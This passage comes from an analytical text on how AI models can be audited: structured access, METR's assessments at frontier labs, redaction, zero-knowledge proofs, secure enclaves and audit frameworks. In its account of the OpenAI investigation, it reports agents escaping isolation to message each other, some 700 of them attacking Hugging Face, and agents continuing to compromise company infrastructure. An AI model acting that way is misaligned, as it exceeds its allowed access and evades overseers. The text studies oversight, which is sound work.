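The Frontier Model Forum also acknowledges that auditors miss some problems when they see only documents. A reviewer who reads the design of a test can notice that it measures the wrong thing, such as general knowledge of microbiology when the concern is whether someone could make a biological weapon. But the reviewer can't detect mistakes in how the company ran the test. Assessors who repeat tests often find such mistakes, along with results that change when someone rewords a prompt slightly.

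Anthropic, a member of the Forum, argues that the need for secrecy is a reason to give evaluators deeper access. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic therefore lets evaluators see this information and asks them to publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. This is the better argument, because someone independent needs to check what the public can't see. But it leaves open how much of the evidence the evaluators may publish.

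### Four ways to let an auditor in

Structured access is a general term for arrangements in which outsiders use or study a model through a channel that the developer controls, without receiving a copy. This table lists four arrangements, starting with the shallowest:

| Arrangement | What the auditor sees | What leaves the building | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research interface | Outputs plus extras, such as probabilities, older versions or fine-tuning on the company's servers | Every output the auditor receives | The auditor, unless the terms of use require approval |
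| Supervised session | Whatever the auditor's programs can compute on company machines while an employee watches | Results that the employee has checked | Largely the company, because it decides which results leave |
| Secure reading room | Documents, code and data on a computer with no network connection | Notes and a few approved copies | The auditor writes the report, but the company can hold back copies |
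| Embedded evaluator | Internal systems and staff, much as an employee would | The report, and whatever the evaluator remembers | The auditor writes the report, and the contract may let the company veto or redact it |

A research interface lets auditors work from their own offices for months. For the hiring model, it might return exact scores, accept thousands of applications for free and keep last year's version available. But the company receives every query, so it can learn which applications the auditor uses as tests. Goyal and colleagues suggest that an auditor and a company could bargain, with the company offering more queries if it won't reveal the model's hidden layers. Given their results, this trade would suit an auditor who wants to measure the gap between two groups, but not one who is looking for manipulated answers.

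In a supervised session, the auditor can use the weights but can't copy them. An auditor of the hiring company could hash the weights on its live server, run a prepared program on the stored applications, and leave with the hash and a page of totals. The main drawback is that the auditor needs to know beforehand what to look for, because testing a later idea requires another appointment.

In US patent cases, a company that has to show its source code to the other side often puts it on a computer with no internet connection, where the other side's experts can read it and print limited portions. An AI company could set up a similar secure reading room for training logs, client contracts and internal test results. But the auditor would see only what the company had put in the room, so they should also ask for an index of the company's full records and choose documents from that.

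An embedded evaluator can search the company's systems directly and question the people who wrote the documents, which makes missing records easier to notice. This arrangement also carries the greatest risk of leaked secrets, because the company cannot control what an evaluator remembers and has to rely on the contract and on choosing people it trusts.

The contract's publication clauses, not the depth of access, determine what the public learns. A veto lets the company stop the whole report, while a redaction right lets it remove information. A contract can also let the auditor tell readers that the company removed something and whether it mattered. METR worked under several combinations of these clauses in 2026.

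### A pilot with four companies

In February and March 2026, METR assessed the risk that AI agents inside a company could start running without human knowledge or permission. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. The companies also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how each company used and monitored AI internally, and how fast it was progressing.

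METR first wrote a private report for each company. The company then decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. It sent the companies a draft a week before publication, but they had no right to approve it. METR considers this a clear improvement on some earlier contracts, which required it to submit reports for approval.

The companies still had a lot of control over the evidence. Each could redact or anonymise any non-public information about itself, and METR told readers about a redaction only when it judged the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions. Some details that supported METR's main claims were redacted without notice. METR adds that needing to maintain good working relationships affected how often it challenged redactions. The report's opening statement that no other important information was redacted is therefore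 METR's judgment.

Each company could also leave the pilot silently at any time before it approved the use of its information, so readers can't tell whether another company joined and then withdrew because it disliked its private report. Like the hiring company that trains 20 models and releases only one that passes the fairness test, a company that can withdraw after seeing its result can keep bad results out of the public record.

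### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on hacking tasks. Agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. OpenAI then invited outsiders to study what had happened. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff and one researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days on OpenAI's premises and answered seven questions agreed with the company.

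OpenAI gave the investigators more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and unedited reasoning. To read every transcript in six days, each investigator would have had to read about 72 extremely long transcripts a day. The investigators delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

The six days were spread over three visits, and the later visits improved the report. The original plan was for two days at the end of July. OpenAI invited the investigators back in early August, after they asked how it had assembled the data, and again in mid-August, after they pointed out in their second draft that the data was incomplete. On the third visit they discovered that "PHASEONE", a term that appeared throughout the messages, was an agent's name. They had thought it was a stage of one of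 the agents' projects, and they might have published that mistake if they had only had the first two days.

The agreement covered only what the agents did and why, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a summary by Redwood researcher Greenblatt (2026). The agreement excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach went, and whether the company's own investigation and planned fixes were adequate. OpenAI also set the dates, which left out the agents' use of unauthorised message boards in training since May and their continued compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July.

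Goyal and colleagues also point out that the investigators could not query the main model involved in the attack. They could read its reasoning from July, but they couldn't change one detail of the task and see whether it would still join in. Their account of the agents' motives therefore relies mostly on what the agents wrote at the time.

OpenAI agreed from the start that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it could redact any other non-public information. For example, the investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the models' raw reasoning, and OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version. The investigators paraphrased some of the others and marked each paraphrase with curly brackets, so readers can see where the original wording is missing, although they have to trust the paraphrase. The investigators also worked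 with OpenAI on how to describe redactions. They had the right to signal at the top of the report if an important redaction remained undescribed, and they reported none.

The result is useful evidence about how the agents behaved during one week in July, but it gives no assurance about OpenAI's safeguards or the company's separate report on the incident. Greenblatt notes that the investigators did not see that report before OpenAI published it, and that checking its claims was outside their remit. A reader who knows only that there was an "independent investigation" could easily assume that the investigators had checked the report.

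### Embedded work at Anthropic

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, under varying terms. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied both redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could see what the public version left out. Anthropic could remove any part of a later review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), or veto its publication. It removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

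On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. According to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026), the team's six members had company computers and desks, and could use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic could not veto the publication of METR's risk analysis.

By then, METR was already working on a large assessment at Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's development of new AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work ran from 12 August to 29 October, took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, and included about 15 interviews. That comes to more than 130 working days, compared with at most 18 on OpenAI's premises.

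Anthropic gave METR far more material than a research interface could provide. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list, which included measurements from several stages of training, the computing power used in each, benchmark scores for internal models, and forecasts for a future model. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic could still decline individual requests. It also reports that METR neither asked for nor received the chance to try the unreleased models itself, so it depended on Anthropic's measurements of them.

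This access let METR compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote internally. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa, Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the company's main indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

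METR could also disagree with the company in public. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from the review, and METR described in the text every redaction that mattered to its conclusions.

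### What readers can learn from a redacted report

The published version of the main assessment was much less complete. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) explains that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers.

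METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. It did so in a notice at the top of the report and in a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Without the notice, readers might have assumed that the published evidence was all METR had. They still can't tell from the notice how strong the missing evidence is, and METR found some redactions hard even to describe without revealing what had been removed.

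The published figures show how much this matters. METR's overall judgment was that Anthropic was probably improving its models on clearly specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Bot Mutiny summarises the benchmark analysis that METR was able to publish:

| Published analysis | Estimated speed-up |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
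| 95% range for the main estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range under other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Estimate with other developers' models included | 1.4 times |

A sceptical reader could choose different assumptions and conclude that Anthropic had hardly sped up. METR also saw the redacted evidence, so its conclusion may have stronger support than the published figures provide, but readers cannot check this.

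METR acknowledges that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. Experts could reasonably disagree about such evidence, so it matters much more who gets to see it than it would for a check that two hashes match, where one trustworthy reader is enough because anyone else would see the same thing. Brinsa notes that METR's own team was not unanimous about the speed-up, and that METR thought readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

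According to an Associated Press report that Brinsa recounts, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. This is a plausible reason to hide measurements of training, but a poor one to hide a result simply because it was embarrassing. The public can't tell whether Anthropic applied it consistently. METR saw the unredacted material and could judge for itself, but it did not endorse Anthropic's reasoning.

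Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them as a condition of getting the report. That view is somewhat persuasive, because METR had no legal power to demand access and a stricter contract might have led to no assessment. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that Anthropic invited METR in when most information about AI risks came from the companies themselves.

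Before the assessment came out, Ajeya Cotra explained in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) why conclusions without evidence are a particular problem in this field. Cotra works at METR and was one of the investigators at OpenAI, but she was writing in a personal capacity. She argues that the science of losing control of AI is still young. Companies rarely make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a system might try to escape human control. If the evidence stays private, other researchers can't help develop the standards that future audits will need.

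Redaction therefore does less damage to an audit with a fixed criterion. Suppose the hiring company's auditor reports an impact ratio of 0.84, based on 10,000 men and 10,000 women, and the company redacts its clients' names. Readers still know what the auditor measured, how precisely, and which threshold to compare it with. They have to trust that the auditor did the work properly, but not the auditor's opinion about what the numbers mean.

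For less settled questions, a second auditor could read the same confidential material and publish a separate conclusion. Lawmakers could also demand the full record. Mowshowitz supports a proposal that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic, and says Congress should ask for METR's unredacted report. To prepare for such a demand, an auditor could publish a cryptographic commitment to the full report on the day the redacted version comes out, so that a court or committee could later check that nobody had altered the full report.

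## Checking a model without seeing it: cryptographic proofs and secure hardware

When METR assessed Anthropic, its staff read confidential measurements and the public had to trust their judgment. With cryptography or secure hardware, a computer can instead run an agreed test on the confidential files and give the auditor only the result, along with evidence that it ran the test correctly. The auditor can't leak the model's weights because they never hold them. Some of these tools can also hide the auditor's questions from the company.

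### What each side wants to hide

The company wants to protect its weights, training methods and data, and the auditor wants to protect the test questions and the scoring method. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Position*, call this the mutual privacy problem. A company that knows the questions and scoring method can train its model to pass. Some questions are also dangerous in themselves, such as those that test a model's knowledge of cyberattacks.

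They define the problem with sets. Let *P*ₘ be the information that the model's owner wants to keep from the evaluator, and *R*ₑ the information that the evaluator needs from the owner. *P*ₑ and *R*ₘ are the evaluator's secrets and the owner's needs. A mutual privacy problem exists if

*P*ₘ ∩ *R*ₑ ≠ ∅ and *P*ₑ ∩ *R*ₘ ≠ ∅,

which means that each side needs something the other wants to hide. An auditor of the hiring model might need its weights to search for hidden flaws. The company might want to read the auditor's queries to make sure that nobody is trying to copy the model, but those queries contain the test applications.

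At present the company usually wins this conflict. Most outside tests run through the developer's own interface, so the developer receives every question. For this reason, the creators of ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles, withheld their most secret questions from OpenAI's o3 model and tested it on a "semi-private" set. Bucknall and colleagues point out that Volkswagen's cars needed special software to recognise an emissions test, whereas an AI developer usually knows when a test is taking place.

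Some providers promise not to store a customer's queries, but the customer can't check. Kang (2026), in *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference*, recounts that in November 2026 the security firm Dragos reported privacy failures at several companies that run models for customers, some involving requests covered by such a promise. OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models, then removed 125 services from its list of those that keep no data.

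Keeping the auditor's methods secret from the developer can also make an audit less effective. After an early outside audit of one of its models, Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about their methods. Bucknall and colleagues reply that the auditors could get much of that benefit from deeper access and more information about the model. Their reply is most convincing for a fixed test with a pass mark, where helping the auditors would also give the company a chance to cheat. It is less convincing for a search for unknown flaws, because the developer's knowledge of its own model is harder to replace there.

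### How a zero-knowledge audit works

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a reader that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. For the hiring model, the statement might be that the committed weights shortlist 30% of the men and 24% of the women in a given test. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) proposed using such proofs to certify the benchmark and fairness scores of models with secret weights. An audit of this kind has four steps:

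1. The company publishes a commitment to its weights, and to its training data if the audit covers them.
2. The auditor fixes the test, which consists of the applications and a program that computes the two selection rates.
3. The company runs the test on the committed files and produces the result together with a proof.
4. The auditor runs a short program that takes the commitment, the test, the result and the proof, and either accepts or rejects.

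This procedure prevents the fairwashing in which a company changes its model's answers for 150 women, because the company can't produce a valid proof for an answer that didn't come from the committed weights.

To make a proof possible, software first rewrites the whole calculation as equations between whole numbers. Multiplication and addition, which make up most of a neural network's work, are easy to express this way. Other operations need extra conditions. Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, give the conditions for showing that *b* is *a*/*c* rounded to the nearest whole number. The company must show that a remainder *r* exists such that

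2*a* + *c* = 2*c* × *b* + *r*, with 0 ≤ *r* < 2*c*.

If *a* is 7 and *c* is 2, the left side is 16, and *b* = 4 works with *r* = 0. A company that claimed *b* = 3 would need *r* = 4, which is too large.

The software then encodes all the equations as polynomials, and the auditor's program checks those polynomials at a random point. Two different polynomials of degree *d* agree at no more than *d* points. If *d* is a million and there are about 10⁷⁶ possible points, a false calculation passes with a probability of about 10⁻⁷⁰. In practice, the software derives the point from a hash of the company's commitments, so the company can't pick a point where a false calculation would pass. The check covers every step of the calculation rather than a sample.

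However, this kind of audit protects only the company's secrets. The company has to see the test to run it, and Bucknall and colleagues note that both South's and Waiwitlikhit's teams assume that it does. The company can't adapt the audited model to the questions, because it commits to the model's weights before it sees them. But it can train its next model on those questions, so the auditor needs new ones for each audit.

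The company also has a good reason to insist on reading the test. A zero-knowledge proof hides everything except the test's result, so an auditor could obtain the model's weights by writing a test that outputs them.

### What it costs to prove a model's answers

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues built one of the first systems that could run such audits on modern neural networks. They tried it on small image classifiers and on a model that recommends films. These were the computing costs:

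| Question | Cost |
|---|---|
| Does the model rank a film lower than a user would expect? (accurate to within 5 percentage points) | $0.42 |
| The same question, to within 1 percentage point | $10.59 |
| Do any of about 1,000 training images resemble a copyright holder's image? | $108 |
| How would the recommendations change if the training had been different? | $8,456 |

The last audit costs the most because the company has to prove two training runs and compare them. The paper compares this figure with the $13 million that the average S&P 500 company pays for a financial audit. That makes the model audit look too cheap, since it covers a single small model rather than a whole company. The copyright audit cost about 11 cents per image. At that rate, auditing a billion images would cost more than $100 million.

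A year later, *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) described software that lets a company run zero-knowledge audits routinely. In its example, a bank has to show an auditor that its credit scores come from the approved model. On a desktop computer, proving one output of a credit model with 7,800 weights took about 0.7 seconds, about 100,000 times as long as the seven millionths of a second needed to calculate the output without a proof. The largest model tested, an image classifier with 3.5 million weights, took about eight seconds per proof.

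The 100,000-fold overhead hardly matters here because the original calculation takes so little computing. If the hiring model were as small as this credit model, the company could prove its scores for 20,000 test applications in about four hours on one computer. Computing time is therefore no longer a good reason to refuse such proofs for small scoring models.

Until recently, such proofs were impractical for large language models. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) reported that the best proofs cost thousands of times as much as ordinary use, citing work from 2024. In November, Anthropic and researchers at several universities and companies released FlashProve, a prototype that greatly reduces this cost. According to Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), a provider can use FlashProve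 to commit to a model and then prove that a given response came from it.

*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports the results for Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion weights. The model uses only about 17 billion of them for each token, so the calculation is smaller than the model's total size suggests.

| Measure | Result |
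|---|---|
| Committing to the weights | 39 minutes, once for about 16 million requests |
| Proving speed on one H100 GPU | About 110 tokens per second |
| Proof for a request of 1,024 tokens | 18.78 megabytes |
| Time to check that proof | About 17 seconds |
| Computing cost compared with ordinary use | About 72 times, or 94 times at the heaviest load tested |

If the hiring company used a model of this size and each application took 1,024 tokens, one GPU could prove the model's answers to 10,000 test applications in about 26 hours, and the proofs would take up 188 gigabytes. That is affordable for an audit, but few providers would spend 72 times as much on every answer they sell.

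An auditor who relies on a proof also relies on the program that checks it, because a bug could make the program accept a false proof. FlashProve comes with two such programs, a fast one and a slow one written in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. Lean guarantees that the slow one accepts only statements covered by the system's security theorem. Both programs gave the same result on every test proof. But Pogorelec notes that the team doesn't promise the paper, the Lean version and the running code all describe the same system, so a person still has to compare them.

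Anyone can make that comparison because the code is public. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* describes a startup, Attestable, that announced a speed of 53 tokens per second for Google's Gemma 4 31B. By 12 August 2026, Attestable had not said which proof system it used or published anything that would let outsiders repeat the measurement. An auditor can't rely on proofs from such a system, even if it is fast.

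FlashProve is still a research project. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic працює над системою для підтвердження ідентичності моделей штучного інтелекту* that there are no plans to deploy it at Anthropic or any other lab.

### Proving how a company trained its model

The hiring company claims that it trained its model only on the data it lists. Re-running a sample of training segments can't fully check this claim, but a zero-knowledge proof of training could settle the rest. In the system of Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, the company commits to every item of data and proves every training step. The starting weights must be random or come from a public model. The system doesn't let the company choose the order of the data, because the company could use the order to plant hidden behaviour. All the arithmetic follows fixed rounding rules, so a forger has no numerical tolerance to exploit.

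Producing these proofs is very slow. For an image classifier with 3.5 million weights, proving a training step on a single image took between 47 and 328 seconds, depending on the numerical precision. At the slowest setting, one pass through a collection of 15,557 skin photographs would take about 59 days on one machine, although many machines could share the work. The paper's figures for whole training runs are estimates, because the researchers carried out the training but did not produce all the proofs.

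The fixed rounding rules lowered the models' accuracy by only 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points. An auditor could check each proof in about a hundredth of a second. But a leading language model has hundreds of thousands of times as many weights and trains on trillions of tokens, so nobody can yet prove its training in this way. The proof also reveals the model's architecture (the number, size and arrangement of its layers), which many companies treat as a trade secret.

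### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is a protected part of a processor that runs a program in isolation and can sign a statement of what it ran. It can hide the model from the auditor and the test from the company at the same time. A typical audit would go as follows:

1. The company and the auditor agree on a program that asks the model the test questions and outputs only the total score. Both read its code and note its hash.
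2. The processor loads the program into the enclave and encrypts the memory it uses, so that even the machine's owner can't read it.
3. The enclave sends both sides a signed statement that contains the program's hash. They check that the hash is right and that the signature comes from a genuine chip.
4. The company sends its weights and the auditor sends the questions, each in an encrypted form that only the enclave can read.
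5. The enclave runs the test and signs the score, together with hashes of the weights and the questions.

The agreed program prevents an auditor from using a "test" to extract the model's weights. The company can see that the program outputs only a score, so it doesn't need to read the questions.

A 2025 proposal called *Attestable Audits* applies this procedure to AI safety benchmarks. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), it lets outsiders verify that a specific model was given a specific test and that nobody changed the result, without trusting the audit organisation's staff or computers. The grant paper adapts the idea to a public funder that uses a model to assess applications, where a rejected applicant or an appeal board is the one who needs proof. Because applicants supply the text that the model reads, the funder also has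 to guard against proposals containing hidden instructions to the model, which an enclave would process like any other text.

OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, has tried enclaves in practice. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a pilot in which researchers brought their own test data to a company's model. Government bodies could use the same setup for test questions they keep secret for national security reasons. A private audit firm could use it to protect questions it spent money writing and to prevent the company from training its model on them.

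The pilots had limits. Bucknall and colleagues note that an early demonstration covered only benchmarks and showed the evaluator the model's architecture. In its own account, OpenMined leaves two further safeguards to future work, one to stop a company from deleting records of what its model predicted and one to stop it from submitting a different model for the audit.

Enclaves slow a model down far less than proofs do. Studies cited by Scaramuzza and colleagues found that enclaves made two older image classifiers between 1.05 and 2.13 times slower, partly because of memory limits that newer chips have largely removed. Nvidia's H100, the GPU used to test FlashProve, can already sign statements about what it runs. Developers also have their own reasons to adopt enclaves. Anthropic has studied them as a way to protect its weights from thieves and its users' data from anyone outside a trusted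 server.

The weakness of an enclave is that its guarantees depend on the chip. In 2018, researchers showed that an attack called Foreshadow could extract the secret key that Intel's enclaves used to sign their statements. Anyone with such a key can sign a score for a test that never ran. Intel issued fixes, but in 2025 another team used an attack called TEE.fail to obtain signing keys from newer Intel and AMD systems. The attack reads the traffic between a processor and its memory, using a device that cost under $1,000 to build.

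The second attack requires physical access to the machine. Chip makers often exclude such attacks from what they promise to prevent, and noze notes that Nvidia excludes sophisticated ones for the H100. This exclusion may be reasonable for a bank that rents a server from a large cloud company, but it is a serious gap in an audit, because the company under audit may own the machine and have a motive to tamper with it. A neutral organisation could host the machine instead. Bucknall and colleagues discuss a neutral intermediary as a separate solution, and warn that developers may not want to give up that much control.

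### Multi-party computation

In secure multi-party computation, several computers work on data that none of them can read. Suppose an application contains the number 7 and the model multiplies it by 3. The auditor splits the 7 into two random-looking shares, 52 and −45, and sends one to each of two servers. The servers multiply their shares by 3 and get 156 and −135, which add up to 21. Neither server learns that the number was 7. If the 3 is also secret, the servers have to exchange messages for each multiplication, and a neural network needs millions or billions of multiplications.

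The method can therefore hide both the model and the test without special chips, as long as the servers don't pool their shares. The messages between servers make it slow. Scaramuzza and colleagues cite a system that needed 22 seconds to produce one token with Llama 2 7B, a model with 7 billion weights. At that speed, a reply of 1,024 tokens would take more than six hours.

Protection against servers that actively cheat costs more. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues estimated that training even a small image classifier with this protection might require 5 petabytes of messages, at a price of about $450,000. The servers also have to be online together during the calculation, which doesn't produce a proof that a regulator could check years later. For audits, multi-party computation makes most sense when the model is small and two organisations with opposed interests can each run a server.

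### How the methods compare

| Method | What stays hidden | Whom or what one must trust | Cost | Scale reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof of answers | The weights, but not the test | The cryptography and the checking program | 72 to 94 times ordinary use for FlashProve | 400 billion weights |
| Zero-knowledge proof of training | The weights and data, but not the architecture | The cryptography and the checking program | 47 to 328 seconds per image in each training step | 3.5 million weights |
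| Secure enclave | The weights and the test | The chip maker, and whoever can touch the machine | 1.05 to 2.13 times ordinary use for two older image classifiers | Models that run on GPUs such as the H100 |
| Multi-party computation | The weights and the test | The servers, which must not pool their shares | 22 seconds per token in one system | 7 billion weights |

The overhead figures come from different models and machines, so they show only rough differences. An enclave is the only one of these methods that is practical today when the model is large and the test must stay secret. A zero-knowledge proof is better when the auditor is willing to reveal the test and wants evidence that doesn't depend on trusting a chip.

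Proofs can also lose their value over time. Scaramuzza and colleagues warn that a large enough quantum computer could break the cryptography behind the proof systems they tested. They accept that risk for their bank, whose audit matters for five to ten years, but recommend a different kind of proof for records that have to last longer.

### Linking the audited model to the one in use

A company could prove that its committed model is fair and then sell employers a different one. Scaramuzza and colleagues call this the deployment integrity gap. Closing it requires proof that live answers also come from the committed model, but proving this for every answer would take too much computation.

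Checking a random sample of answers makes proofs practical. At the end of each day, the provider could commit to all its questions and answers, and the auditor would then choose 300 at random and ask for proofs. This would probably expose a provider that had used another model for 1% of its answers. At FlashProve's speed, proving 300 answers of 1,024 tokens each would take about 47 minutes on one GPU. The sample would probably miss a provider that cheated only one small customer, so customers should also be able to request proofs for their own answers.

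Another way to save computing is to check only part of each calculation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the provider commits to all the intermediate values of a calculation, then reveals a few along randomly chosen paths. This cut the proving time from minutes to milliseconds for an image classifier and for Llama 2 7B, but the auditor sees some of the model's internal values and gets a weaker guarantee than from a full proof.

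Any proof of live answers has to match the live system exactly. Proof software often stores a model's numbers less precisely than the original does, and Scaramuzza and colleagues put the resulting error at up to 0.1%. An applicant who scores 70.03 in the live system, just above a cut-off of 70, might score 69.97 in the proof. An honest company could therefore fail the check, so the auditor and the company need to agree beforehand on how to treat such cases.

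Despite these difficulties, proof of a model's version may be the first use of the technology that developers adopt. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report from a meeting of specialists, describes it as feasible with current methods and commercially useful. It would let auditors check whether their results still apply to the model in use. It would also help a developer notice if an employee or intruder had tampered with its model, so the developer has a reason to pay for it even if no auditor asks.

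### What a valid proof leaves open

A proof shows that someone carried out a stated calculation on committed files, but the calculation may be a poor test. For example, a hiring model that marks down career breaks would still pass the test with paired applications, and the proof of that result would be valid.

The company may also commit to misleading files. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues acknowledge that their system doesn't protect against data that someone manipulated beforehand. A proof of training wouldn't reveal that the hiring company's examples were rankings from a larger model that had learned from clients' past decisions. An auditor would still need records and staff to find out where the examples came from.

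A proof covers only the files named in its statement, so a proof about the weights doesn't cover the system prompt or the cut-off score. Scaramuzza and colleagues therefore commit to the model, settings and lookup tables as a bundle, and any change to the bundle requires new proofs. A lawyer or regulator still has to decide whether the proven statement is the one that matters under the law.

All of these tools require the auditor to write the question down before seeing the evidence, which investigators often can't do. Before their first visit to OpenAI, for example, the investigators would not have known to ask what "PHASEONE" meant. An auditor could run a series of small tests in an enclave and choose each one based on the previous result, but every result reveals a little more about the model, so the company would want to limit the number of tests.

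In principle, an auditor could put an AI agent into the enclave to explore the confidential files and write a report. The enclave could prove which agent had run, but not that its judgment was good, and the agent in *AuditBench* often missed hidden behaviour even with its best tool. A written report would also protect the company less than a numerical score, because it can contain trade secrets. The company would probably ask to read the report first, and the two sides would again have to negotiate over redactions.

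## Audit frameworks and what each one checks

A cryptographic proof can show that a company ran a test correctly, but somebody still has to choose the test. An audit framework makes many such choices in advance. It lists what the auditor should examine, which criteria to apply and what evidence to use, so that different auditors do comparable work.

Some AI audit frameworks examine how an organisation manages AI, through its policies, responsibilities and procedures. Others examine one product, such as a hiring model or an AI agent. A third group, so far mostly proposals, checks the safety claims of companies that develop the most advanced models. A supplier could give an employer a favourable report from any of the three groups, but each kind of report would cover different things.

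### The internal audit of 2020

Both 2026 proposals described below build on *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji and colleagues, 2020). The paper proposes an audit that a company's own staff carry out before a product launches. Most of the audit's tools come from older industries. Failure modes and effects analysis, from safety engineering, systematically lists the ways a design could fail and the consequences. The design history file, from medical device manufacturing, records every design decision, review and change.

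The criterion is the company's own published principles, such as fairness or privacy. The audit has five stages:

1. Scoping: the auditors read the product request, confirm which principles apply, and write an ethical review and a social impact assessment. They barely touch the system.
2. Mapping: they record who built which part, interview staff and begin the list of possible failures.
3. Artifact collection: they check that the development team has produced the expected documents. These include a datasheet for the data and a model card, which describes a model's intended use and its performance for different groups.
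4. Testing: they try to make the system fail in the ways they listed, then rank each risk by likelihood and severity.
5. Reflection: they compare the results with the principles, agree a repair plan with the engineers and write a summary report.

Raji and colleagues illustrate the process with two invented clients of a consultancy. One wants a photo booth that takes a picture when it detects a smile. The mapping stage reveals that it could exclude autistic people and people from cultures with different norms about smiling. The datasheet shows that about 78% of the people in the training photos were 45 or younger. The consultancy could respond by adding more varied photos and leaving the automatic trigger off by default.

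The other client wants a tool to screen for child abuse. A false alarm could separate a family, and a missed case could lead to a child's death, so the audit might lead the consultancy to cancel the project. Outsiders who test a finished product, as ProPublica did with COMPAS, do so too late to stop its development.

Internal auditors can also interview anyone and sometimes make a team write a missing document. But they share an interest with the company they are checking, as Raji and colleagues acknowledge. Another weakness is that principles such as "fairness" set no numerical limit on how much worse a model can perform for one group. Raji and colleagues hope that the field will develop thresholds like those in safety engineering. Without such a threshold, the hiring company could complete all five stages and approve a model that shortlists women at 70% of the rate for men. Outsiders would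 learn of this only if the company published the report.

### Frameworks for an organisation's management

The US standards agency NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 as voluntary guidance. It divides risk management into four functions. Under "govern", an organisation sets policies and assigns responsibility. Under "map", it describes a system's purpose and the people it could affect. Under "measure", it chooses tests and tracks the results, and under "manage", it decides which risks to deal with and how. The hiring company might list rejected applicants as an affected group, choose the impact ratio as a measure, and decide who must act if the ratio falls below 0.8.

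The functions in the NIST framework cover a system's whole life, including its retirement. The framework has no pass mark, and NIST doesn't certify anyone against it. Each organisation decides which of the listed outcomes matter to it and how much risk it will accept. A company's statement that it "follows the NIST framework" is therefore too vague to audit unless the company names the outcomes and systems it means.

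ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from December 2023, is stricter. It sets requirements for an AI management system, which is the set of policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to control its AI. The organisation has to assess the risks of its systems and their effects on people, audit itself, have senior managers review the results, and correct any problems. An annex lists 38 controls on matters such as data quality, testing, event logs and suppliers. The organisation must state which controls it applies and justify leaving out the rest.

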